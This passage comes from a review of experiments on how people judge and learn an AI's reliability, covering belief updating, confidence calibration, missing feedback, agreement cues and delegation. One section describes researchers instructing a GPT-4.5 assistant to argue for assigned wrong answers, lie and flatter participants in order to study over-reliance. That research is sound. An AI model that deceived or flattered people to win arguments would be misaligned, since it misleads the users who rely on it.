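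How much people should generalize from an AI's performance on one task to another depends on how correlated its abilities are, and people seem to overestimate that correlation. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw an answer to one question and predicted whether the same respondent would get another question right. Their confidence predicted the actual result less well when the respondent was a language model than when it was a human. People may be applying to AI a habit that works reasonably well with other people.

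The figure of 3 to 4 points probably overstates the effect of experience. A participant may end one task and start the next with high expectations simply because she is an optimist. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, the estimate fell to 0.4 points per 10 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That estimate is probably too low, because the comparison uses only two transitions per person, and an unusually high belief at the start of the middle task distorts both.

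The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is a better guide, because the researchers controlled it and randomised the order of the tasks. Each extra 10 points of accuracy raised the next prior by 0.9 points. A person who had just seen the AI get 90% of image questions right would start the next task with a prior about 5 points higher than someone who had seen it get 30% of grammar questions right. Experience seems to carry over, but only modestly. However, low accuracy always came with the grammar task, so something else about that task may have lowered people's expectations of the AI.

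Participants had little idea in advance which tasks the AI would do well on. The AI was three times as accurate on images as on grammar, but participants' priors for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points after controlling for their belief at the end of the previous task. Carrying over too much from the last task matters more when a person has no other expectations to offset it.

### From belief to delegation

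The argument about experience also requires that people rely more on an AI when they believe it is more accurate, and in this experiment they did. On each decision, participants chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer. If a person who believes the AI is right 50% of the time delegates half of her decisions, the fitted model predicts that a person who believes it is right 80% of the time will delegate about 63% of hers on the same task.

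People who were more confident in their own ability, however, delegated less. With the same belief about the AI, someone 30 points more confident would delegate about 39% of decisions instead of 50%. Biswas and colleagues did not assign beliefs or confidence at random, so these are associations, but they fit the idea that people weigh the AI's ability against their own.

Someone who cared only about getting answers right would switch abruptly to delegating once she thought the AI was more accurate than she was. In the data, delegation rises gradually as people's belief in the AI increases, partly because the data average over people with different abilities. But the gradual rise also means that a modest correction to someone's belief may change few of her decisions.

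The task affected delegation more than a typical difference in belief did. At the same reported belief, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for image questions as for grammar questions, a gap equivalent to a 65-point difference in belief. Participants may have thought they could handle grammar without help. Or they may have learned more about the AI than they reported, so that their choices reflected its accuracy better than their ratings did. The tasks differed in both difficulty and AI accuracy, so the data can't separate these explanations.

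### Ratings that do not move

In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, about two-thirds of ratings did not change after feedback, and the rest moved, on average, nearly as far as the benchmark. Because people may also learn without reporting it, even a complete record of each person's ratings, in order, could not show whether those whose ratings did not change had ignored the evidence.

Suppose the evidence warrants a 6-point fall after each of nine wrong answers. One participant ignores two answers, lowers her belief by the full 6 points after the third, and repeats this pattern. Another lowers her belief by 2 points after every answer but moves the slider only when the difference reaches 6 points. Both leave two-thirds of their ratings unchanged and have a slope of exactly 1 among the ratings that changed, even though the first is inattentive and the second attends to every answer but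 learns at a third of the proper rate.

Only about 9% of the actual ratings changed by less than 5 points, while 23.6% changed by 5 points or more. There may be few small changes because people round their answers or wait before moving the slider, or because they respond rarely but strongly.

Research on simpler tasks gives good reason to suspect that a slider affects the responses people give. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, had people watch 2,000 draws from a box of coloured rings and estimate the proportion of blue ones. In similar earlier experiments, people typically kept the same estimate for many draws and then jumped to a new one. To keep an estimate they only had to click a button that was already under the cursor, but to change it they had to drag a slider. Forsgren and colleagues varied the effort of responding and whether people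 knew that the proportion could change, and the pattern of responses changed noticeably. They concluded that the estimates people report match their internal estimates only imperfectly.

Still, laziness with the slider is unlikely to explain all the unchanged ratings. Participants who never changed a rating were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. Among those who changed at least one, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Feedback conflicted with both groups' stated beliefs to almost the same degree, so the people who never changed a rating weren't simply right already. Some of them may have learned without changing their ratings. Testing this would require analyzing ratings and choices together, to see whether people delegate differently after feedback that leaves their ratings unchanged.

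People were much more likely to change a rating when the AI's result conflicted strongly with it, for example when an AI they had rated at 90% got an answer wrong, so the changes were not just random exceptions to a general indifference. This pattern would make sense if a conflict had to reach some threshold before people changed their beliefs, or only before they made the effort to report a change.

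Ten answers per task are too few to say much more about individuals. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed longer records from 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. Each student made 120 to 160 decisions. They classified each ship themselves, saw the aid's recommendation, learned the correct answer, and then rated the aid's chance of being right next time.

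Strickland and colleagues compared seven models of learning and a baseline with no learning. Several of the models used an error-driven rule:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate stays the same, so recent answers always count for more than old ones. Under Bayes' rule, each new answer would count for less as evidence accumulates.

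In the model that performed best overall, a person keeps two such estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. She reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case she reports the fast one. In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.38 and the threshold was 0.35. Suppose both estimates start at 75% and the aid makes a mistake. The slow estimate falls to 73% and the fast one to about 47%. The gap is within the threshold, so she reports 73%. After another mistake, the estimates are 71% and 29%, and she reports 29%. Her reported estimate falls by 2 points after the first mistake and 44 after the second, so the order in which errors arrive can matter as well as their number.

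In every condition, the Bayesian model best described at most 9% of the people whose data clearly favoured one model. The others may still have been rational, because the Bayesian model assumes that the aid's accuracy never changes, and in most conditions it changed without warning. Someone who expects changes should give recent answers more weight.

The no-learning baseline was clearly the best model for between 7% and 47% of these people, depending on the condition. The share was highest where the aid's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70% and later recovered. Participants in that condition had also been told at the start that the aid was 90% reliable, so many of them had little reason to change their first estimate much.

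### Learning what an AI's confidence means

These ratings all concern an AI's average accuracy. A user can improve her decisions further if she learns which answers to doubt, and many AI systems give confidence scores that can help. But an AI that is "90% confident" may be right far less often. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for misleading scores.

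In one experiment, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had more dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the verdict was right. They found out immediately and earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so looking carefully didn't help. Because the AI was right half the time, always trusting it or always doubting it would score 50%.

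Each person did this 50 times with one of four versions of the AI. The standard version was usually more than 50% confident when right and less than 50% confident when wrong. The overconfident version reported higher confidence throughout, so the best policy was to believe it only when its confidence was above about 75%. For the underconfident version, the best cutoff was about 25%. The last version reversed the scale, so low confidence meant the answer was probably right.

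| AI's confidence | Accuracy of judgements, trials 1–10 | Accuracy of judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 62% | 86% |
| **Overconfident** | 55% | 87% |
| **Underconfident** | 62% | 88% |
| **Reversed** | 42% | 69% |

Higher accuracy here had to come from better discrimination, since a general increase or decrease in trust would gain nothing. As a formula, the discrimination measure *d′* is:

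*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The two rates are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted. The function *z* converts each rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 18% becomes −0.92. At the end of the standard condition, *d′* was therefore 1.28 − (−0.92), or 2.20.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
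| **Standard, early** | 72% | 48% | 0.63 |
| **Standard, late** | 90% | 18% | 2.20 |
| **Overconfident, early** | about 72% | 62% | about 0.3 |
| **Overconfident, late** | 92% | 19% | 2.28 |
| **Reversed, early** | 51% | 68% | −0.44 |
| **Reversed, late** | 73% | 35% | 1.00 |

The negative value means that people facing the reversed scale initially believed wrong answers more often than right ones. By the end, people in all three conditions in the table accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Learning an AI's average accuracy can't produce both changes, because it moves the two acceptance rates in the same direction.

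These values are far above the *d′* of about 0.4 that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets of people taking AI advice. But Li and Steyvers made the confidence scores unusually informative. Someone who knew exactly how the scores worked could have correctly judged whether the AI was right for 97% of its answers, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 4. People using a real system with vaguer scores would have less to learn from.

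Li and Steyvers classed 44% of participants in the reversed condition as non-learners, meaning they judged no more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% were non-learners in each of the other conditions. The reversed condition's average of 69% therefore combines people who had mastered the reversed scale with people who were close to guessing.

### A model of how people learn the scale

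To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model to their choices. It assumes that a person translates the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into her own estimate of the chance that it is right, *v*:

log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*)

The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so they are 0 at 50% and rise or fall symmetrically on either side. The intercept *b* represents baseline trust, and raising it makes the person more trusting at every level of confidence. The slope *w* measures how much she attends to the confidence score. If *w* is 0, she ignores the score, and if *w* is negative, she treats high confidence as a bad sign.

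When she learns whether the AI was right, she adjusts both numbers in proportion to her error:

- new *b* = *b* + learning rate × (*g* − *v*)
- new *w* = *w* + learning rate × (*g* − *v*) × log-odds(*c*)

*g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the fitted model, participants typically started with *b* of about 0.6 and *w* of about 0.69. If the AI is 80% confident, log-odds(*c*) is 1.39, so log-odds(*v*) is 0.6 + 0.69 × 1.39, or about 1.56, which makes *v* about 83%.

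Suppose the AI turns out to be wrong and both learning rates are 0.18. Her error is −0.83. Baseline trust falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and the slope falls from 0.69 to 0.48. The next time the AI is 80% confident, log-odds(*v*) is about 1.12, so she gives it a 75% chance of being right.

That single error also changes how she reads other scores. The learning rate of 0.18 is only the value on which Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions before fitting the model, and the rates they then estimated varied widely. For the overconfident AI, the average rates after an error were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for the slope. Starting from the same beliefs, the two sets of rates give:

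| AI's stated confidence | Perceived accuracy before the error | After it, both rates 0.18 | After it, rates 0.46 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| **50%** | 65% | 61% | 55% |
| **20%** | 41% | 45% | 34% |

Both sets of rates lead to 75% at the score where the error occurred, but she learns different things from the error. With equal rates, she mostly learns that the score is less informative than she thought, so she trusts answers with 20% confidence slightly more than before. With the rates from the overconfident condition, she learns that the AI is worse than she thought at every confidence level. That is the right lesson about an overconfident AI, because its scores are too high but still separate right answers from wrong ones.

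With the underconfident AI the pattern reversed, and people raised their baseline trust mainly after seeing it get answers right. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that are most informative about the AI they are using. The model matches 75% of individual decisions, where guessing would match 50%. But participants would also improve with practice if they followed a different rule, just looking for a cutoff and moving it up or down after each mistake.

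In the model, people who learned the reversed scale and people who didn't both started with a positive slope. By the end, the average slope was −2.15 for learners and 0.01 for non-learners, so the non-learners had apparently stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't started treating it as a bad one. The fitted learning rates for the slope were much higher among learners (0.50 after errors, compared with 0.015 for non-learners). These estimates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it, because Li and Steyvers sorted people by how well they ended up doing.

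### Why learning looks fast in one study and slow in the other

Li and Steyvers found large improvements within nine minutes, whereas Biswas and colleagues found that people updated their beliefs at half the ideal rate. Much of this difference comes from how they measured learning. Li and Steyvers mainly compared people's later judgements with their earlier ones, while Biswas and colleagues compared changes in stated belief with those of an ideal learner. Someone can improve quickly on their earlier judgements and still fall well short of an ideal learner.

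Choosing correctly also requires a less accurate belief than rating correctly does. In the dots experiment, a person only needed to be on the right side of 50% to judge an answer correctly. If the AI's answer had a 95% chance of being right and she put it at 60%, she would still choose correctly, although her belief was 35 percentage points off. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the same belief would count as a large error.

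Participants in the dots experiment seem to have learned incompletely. Given how Li and Steyvers generated the scores, the ideal slope was about 8 in the standard, overconfident and underconfident conditions, because the chance that the AI was right rose very steeply around the cutoff. Participants' slopes reached only 2.7 to 2.9. With the overconfident AI, the fitted values imply that people came to believe it when its confidence was above about 66%, much closer to the best cutoff than their starting point of around 30%. They had roughly found the cutoff but didn't respond to scores on either side of it as decisively as they could have. Careless clicks would also flatten the slope, so some of the shortfall may not be a failure to learn.

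That shortfall fits the findings of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), which used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If the same holds for judgements about AI, the rate of one half would vary with the strength of the evidence. People might update too little after watching an AI fail a test it should easily pass, and too much after an ambiguous mistake.

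People also had to learn different things in the two experiments. An average is hard to learn from a few outcomes. If an AI is right 60% of the time, the share of right answers in a random sample of ten will often be 15 points too high or too low, so a cautious person shouldn't change their estimate much. In the dots experiment, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and people had 50 trials with one AI instead of ten on each of three tasks. A simple rule such as "believe it above 70%" would have worked well with the overconfident version.

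Another difference is that people in the dots experiment had only the AI's score and the feedback to go on, so they had good reason to study the score. Someone checking grammar can also consult her own sense of whether a sentence is correct. This could help her learn which kinds of sentence the AI gets wrong. It could also draw her attention away from the AI's record, or lead her to delegate so little that its accuracy hardly matters to her.

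The students classifying ships could use their own judgement, and their ratings of the aid moved towards its true accuracy but lagged behind it, even over more than a hundred decisions. This suggests that people can be slow to learn even when they have their own evidence. But the students were also estimating an average that kept changing, so comparing them with the participants in the dots experiment can't isolate the effect of having that evidence. A direct test would repeat the dots experiment with a visible difference between the colours for half of the participants, and ask everyone for a percentage as well as a verdict.

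Until someone runs such a test, the dots experiment is the better evidence that people can learn to recognise an AI's mistakes, while the experiment by Biswas and colleagues better shows how slowly people's stated estimates of its average accuracy may change. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers may not need to make every AI's confidence scores accurate if people can correct for misleading ones. Relying on this would be risky where users seldom learn the right answer. Everyone in these experiments learned it after every decision, and when Jones and colleagues removed feedback from their conversation experiments, people's trust did not come to match the assistant's reliability.

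## What happens when nobody says whether the AI was right

People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing a wrong answer. They may find out later, but Jones and colleagues give several reasons why they often don't. Advice about diet or careers can take years to prove good or bad. If an employer turns down a job application that an AI helped to write, the AI's help may have been poor, or another candidate may have been stronger. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a settled answer.

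A published accuracy figure is only a partial substitute for feedback. In *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju warn that a model's accuracy on one dataset may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a different kind of data.

### Feedback that depends on the user's choices

When feedback does arrive, the user's own behaviour affects how much of it she sees. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and gets 20 wrong, and its user notices 5 of the errors. She assumes that the other 95 answers are right, so an AI that is 80% accurate looks 95% accurate to her. If *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the share of its errors that she notices:

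apparent accuracy = 1 − *e* × *d*

More experience doesn't correct this. After 1,000 answers she will have noticed about 50 of 200 errors, so the AI will still look 95% accurate, but she will feel more confident in that figure. She may also prefer the less accurate of two systems. An AI that makes 10 errors in 100 looks 92% accurate if she notices 8 of them, so it seems worse than the first AI, which makes twice as many errors.

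Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out whether the AI was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of college admissions, where nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Suppose a college follows an AI's advice to admit 100 applicants and reject another 100. Eighty of the admitted applicants do well, but 50 of the rejected ones would have done well too. The AI was right about 130 of the 200 applicants, or 65%, but the college sees only how the admitted students do and concludes that the AI is right 80% of the time.

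A user who gives up on an AI stops getting evidence about its accuracy. If that accuracy then rises from 60% to 90%, she will still believe the AI is poor. A user who overrates an AI keeps using it, so he has a chance to discover his mistake if he can recognise the AI's errors. Biswas and colleagues avoided the loss of evidence by giving participants feedback on the AI even when they had made the decision themselves. Outside a laboratory, people who ignore an AI rarely go back to see what it would have advised.

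### Five conversations with one assistant

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can judge an AI's reliability without feedback. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the water level in a swimming pool falls when someone in a canoe on the pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, but only 19% of students in a pilot study got this right.

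Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on a February 2025 preview version of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model which answer to defend in each conversation, allowed it to lie and asked it to build rapport. The students knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the student's group, it defended the right answer in all four, two or none of them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's original answer and was right about half the time in each group. The students learned the correct answer after every conversation. A second experiment, with 128 students, used the same procedure without this feedback.

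| Assistant's record | Won the student over on the final question, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 95% | 90% |
| **Right half the time** | 80% | 88% |
| **Never right** | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied much more on the assistant that had always been right than on the one that had never been right. The middle group's reliance was not statistically significantly different from that of either other group. Without feedback, the assistant's track record had no measurable effect on how much students relied on it.

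These percentages need a baseline, because some people would change an answer they were unsure of whatever the assistant did. Jones and colleagues put the chance of such a switch at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence before the conversation, so it ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone who has no idea. The final question was one that the student felt least sure about. Average confidence on it was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. Even with feedback, students whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row switched clearly more often than that.

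The students may still have been rational. Suppose a student began by believing that the AI was right 80% of the time, and held that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten of its answers. Under Bayesian updating, four errors should reduce her estimate to 8/14, or 57%. Her own answer to the final question had about a 50% chance of being right, so switching was still slightly better. If her initial belief had been worth only two answers, her estimate would have fallen to 27% and she should have kept her own answer. Jones and colleagues didn't measure what the students believed at the start, so the 61% could include both students with firm initial beliefs and students with weak ones.

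The choice of questions probably also explains an apparent recovery of trust. In the feedback experiment, the assistant that was never right persuaded 56% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, but 61% in the fifth. Students had answered the first four questions with an average confidence of 91%. People are easier to persuade when they are unsure, so the rise in the fifth conversation probably comes from the change of question.

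### What the students had to go on

The first four questions also made good and bad assistants hard to tell apart without feedback. The student had answered all four confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. An assistant that was always right agreed with her two correct answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while an assistant that was never right did the reverse. Either way, the assistant agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, so she could judge it only by the quality of its arguments.

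The arguments helped a little. In the experiment without feedback, when the assistant disputed one of the first four answers, it changed the student's mind 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. Many students therefore resisted false arguments on questions they felt sure about. Yet on the final question, students relied equally on the assistant that was always right and the one that was never right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

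Across all four experiments, the advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident people were. In conversations where the assistant's track record couldn't have affected the result, the advantage estimated from a statistical model was about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People are therefore worst at spotting a false argument on the questions where they most need advice.

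The model sometimes revealed that it was defending a wrong answer by abandoning the answer it had been told to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and when the model had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. But it conceded in only 4% of all conversations, and other features of its messages were less useful for spotting a wrong answer. When it flattered the student in its first message, it was more likely to win the argument. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it made the model more persuasive. Students who rated themselves as experts on a subject were no harder to persuade.

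### Persuading people who were right

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed in ways other than whether they received feedback. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also compared having a conversation with the AI to receiving a static hint, a single message that gave the AI's answer without reasons.

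This time the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded was over-relying on it. The chance baseline was about 3%.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had never been right |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38% | 48% |
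| **Hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **Hint, no feedback** | 19% | 16% |

The track record again mattered only when people received feedback. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that people preferred the worse assistant.

Feedback did not reduce over-reliance overall on this final question. It made students less likely to accept false advice from an assistant that had never been right, but more likely to accept it from one that had always been right. Averaged over the two kinds of assistant, the rate of accepting false advice was 44% with feedback and 43% without. Feedback can still be useful, because an assistant with a perfect record would rarely be wrong in ordinary use and relying on it would usually be the right choice.

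Overall, conversations persuaded people 42% of the time and hints 17%. Jones and colleagues also expected the track record to matter more in conversations, because they give people more to judge. The track record made a difference of 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 for hints, but percentages have less room to fall when they start low, so the researchers compared odds. A perfect record multiplied the odds of success by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 for hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changes in people's confidence gave borderline evidence that the record mattered more in conversations.

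The simplest explanation is that the students learned whether the assistant's verdicts were worth following, as they might with any indicator, and that its arguments made those verdicts more persuasive. This explanation does not require the students to have formed a bond with the assistant.

### Did people start with high trust and lose it?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see it fail, rather than building trust as they see it succeed. The most direct evidence comes from their fourth experiment, which used an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and gave all participants feedback. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. In the last, it persuaded 90% if it had been right every time before, an increase that could be due to chance, and 55% if it had been right only half the time.

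There is good evidence that people lose trust after failures, but weaker evidence that they don't gain it after successes. A success rate of 83% leaves little room for an increase. The comparison also favored the first conversation, because the AI was right in 80% of the disagreements there but in only half of those in the final conversation. When the researchers compared conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right, its success rate rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record, although another version of the analysis found weaker evidence of a rise.

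The third experiment also suggests that people can gain trust. Among students whose assistant had always been right, 67% of those who had received feedback switched to its answer, compared with 38% of those who had received none. Jones and colleagues don't test this difference, but it is larger than chance would normally produce with groups of this size. Seeing the assistant's successes confirmed seems to have made students more willing to give up an answer they felt sure of.

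High initial reliance doesn't necessarily mean high trust, either. In the feedback groups of the third experiment, when people disagreed with the assistant in their first conversation, it changed their minds 61% to 74% of the time, while hints did so only about 30% of the time. If people had trusted AI highly from the start, they should have followed more of the hints. The assistant's arguments therefore probably account for much of the high initial reliance in conversations.

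The students' ratings, which are closer to a measure of trust, didn't always match their reliance. Without feedback, students in the second experiment thought the always-right assistant said incorrect things less often than the never-right one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but relied on both equally. With feedback, students in the first experiment rated the never-right assistant's reliability only 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it 61% of the time. They were also at best undecided about whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

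### AI and human advisers

The fourth experiment also compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Jones and colleagues analysed the decisions of 263 people, none of whom knew in advance which kind of adviser they would get.

| Share won over | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **All five conversations** | 83% | 65% |
| **First conversation, when the adviser disagreed** | 83% | 50% |
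| **Final conversation, adviser had always been right** | 90% | 51% |
| **Final conversation, adviser had been right half the time** | 55% | 45% |

The figures for all five conversations include cases where the person already agreed with the adviser, so they overstate how often advisers changed anyone's mind. The first disagreements are a better comparison because the advisers had no track record yet. The AI's lead was larger in those cases.

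This does not show that people trust AI more than human experts. The researchers told the human advisers which answer to defend, and about half the time it differed from the answer they had given themselves. Many knew little about the subject. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI's messages were also about four times as long.

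Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. Advisers won people over at similar rates whichever people believed (51% and 47%). This suggests that what the advisers wrote mattered more than whether people thought they were AIs.

A perfect record helped the AI greatly but gave human advisers no measurable benefit. Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect a machine to behave more consistently, so they treat its past as a better guide to its future. Or the human advisers may have lost the benefit of a good record by explaining their correct answers poorly.

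### How people judged human advisers without feedback

Earlier research had found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that advisers gained reputations quickly and lost good ones more easily than they gained them. As Jones and colleagues describe the task, participants guessed the dates of historical events and received an estimate with a range. For the signing of the US constitution, in 1787, a range from 1100 to 2020 would show that the adviser had little idea. An estimate of 1450 would look absurd to anyone who knew roughly when the country was founded. An estimate of 1778 might help the participant remember the date and confirm that the adviser was close.

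A two-option question removes most of these cues. An adviser who dates the constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, but one who says the water in the pool will rise has given the answer most people find natural. A fluent model can also give a plausible reason for either option.

Agreement with one's own view is a more general cue, and Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, worked out when it is useful. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* on two-option questions, her adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

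agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If a user is right 70% of the time, she will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The 20-point gap in accuracy produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. She would need to consult each adviser about 300 times for the gap in agreement to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance. With feedback on every answer, about 40 consultations with each would be enough.

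Someone who is right only half the time will agree with any adviser 50% of the time, however good or bad the adviser is. Jones and colleagues created this situation by choosing opening questions that students had answered wrongly half the time. Their results therefore apply best to subjects where people's confident beliefs are no better than chance. Where people know more, they can learn something about an AI from how often it agrees with them, even if nobody supplies the right answers.

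A person can better judge an adviser's accuracy from how often they agree if she gives agreement more weight when she is confident. If she is right on 95% of the questions she feels sure about, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 77% of them, which is close to the adviser's actual accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

They tested it with a task in which people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which had more. Participants were right about 70% of the time. In the first experiment, 46 people each met four virtual advisers 100 times, and half of them received feedback. Both groups moved further towards the advice of accurate advisers. The group without feedback also rated the accurate advisers as more competent, but that difference could have been due to chance. The experiment shows that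 people learned something without feedback, but the groups were too small to show that they learned equally well.

### When the adviser makes the same mistakes

Agreement becomes misleading when an adviser shares the person's errors. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung gave advisers different combinations of accuracy and agreement. In ten typical encounters, a participant was right seven times and wrong three times. Two of the advisers differed as follows:

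| | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared her mistakes** | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| **Corrected her mistakes** | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |

Advisers who corrected participants' mistakes were much more useful, but without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent. Accuracy had no measurable effect on these ratings and a small effect on how far participants moved towards the advice. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, though participants still gave some extra credit for agreement.

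A third experiment kept accuracy and overall agreement the same for every adviser. Without feedback, people favoured an adviser who tended to agree when they were confident over one whose agreement didn't depend on their confidence. With feedback, they gave the highest ratings to an adviser who agreed less often when they were confident than when they were unsure, and so told them more they didn't already know.

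Lu and Yin found that people also judge AI by how often it agrees with them. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, the researchers chose cases where most people feel confident, and had the model give the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Without feedback, participants whose model had agreed with the majority more often relied on it more in the next ten predictions. Some of the confident majority answers were wrong, so repeating common mistakes could increase people's reliance on a model.

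In another experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 predictions that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. From then on, people's reliance depended mostly on this figure and no longer on agreement. One overall score at the end of a batch may therefore be enough to replace agreement as a guide, even without feedback on each answer, but it wouldn't teach users which answers to doubt.

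Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found that agreement had almost no effect on reliance. They asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and an algorithm agreed with them on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. This conflicts less with Lu and Yin's result than it seems to, because the study varied agreement on cases where people felt unsure, and people using the agreement-in-confidence heuristic should learn little about an algorithm from such cases. The researchers had also told everyone that the algorithm's probability estimates were accurate on average, so participants had less need to judge it by agreement.

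Agreement did have one effect in that study, which was that people without feedback became more confident in their predictions if their algorithm agreed with them more often. If an AI shares its users' biases, they may end up both trusting it and more confident in their own mistakes.

### Recommendations of unknown reliability

The experiments by Jones and colleagues gave people only five encounters with an assistant that tried hard to persuade them. In a July 2026 experiment with a longer series of plain recommendations, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026, *Learning from an Unknown DGP*) showed each of 377 people 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their estimate. Half knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, while the others had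 read that it was right about 76% of the time.

If an estimate counts as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%, participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing the AI's verdict and 66.2% afterwards. Always following the AI would have made them right 76.3% of the time, and 91% of them scored below that. With brief recommendations and no feedback, the main problem was under-reliance on the AI.

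People moved their estimates by an average of 7 points towards the AI's verdict, but the size of the change depended heavily on what they already thought. When the AI confirmed a confident judgement, they hardly moved. When it contradicted one, they moved a lot:

| Estimate before the AI said "More likely Over 21" | Average change | Change by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| **40–50%** | 8 points | about 24 points |
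| **10% or less (average 2.5%)** | 29 points | about 4 points |

The last column is calculated from the AI's record. The AI gave this verdict for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so the verdict should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 83/30, or about 2.8. This assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's and that her first estimate is well calibrated. The second assumption is doubtful for the extreme estimates. Someone who says 2.5% is probably wrong more often than one time in 40, so part of the large change may have been a sensible correction. The small change among people who were unsure is harder to defend, because they had the most to gain from the AI.

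Kovach and colleagues found no sign that people changed how they responded to the AI over the 160 rounds. When the AI contradicted a participant's confident judgement and she mostly kept to it, she might have taken the disagreement as evidence that the AI was wrong. With statistical controls, this had almost no effect on how much she changed her judgement in the next round. At the end, people who had received no information about the AI estimated its accuracy at 67% on average, and those who had read the figure of 76% estimated it at 68%. The information made individual estimates somewhat less scattered but barely changed how people used the recommendations.

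Participants could have learned little here from how often they agreed with the AI. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, people who were right 62% of the time would have agreed with it on about 56% of faces, compared with 50% for an AI that was no better than chance. Over 160 faces, chance alone typically shifts the agreement rate by about 4 points.

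## First impressions, visible errors and changes in the system

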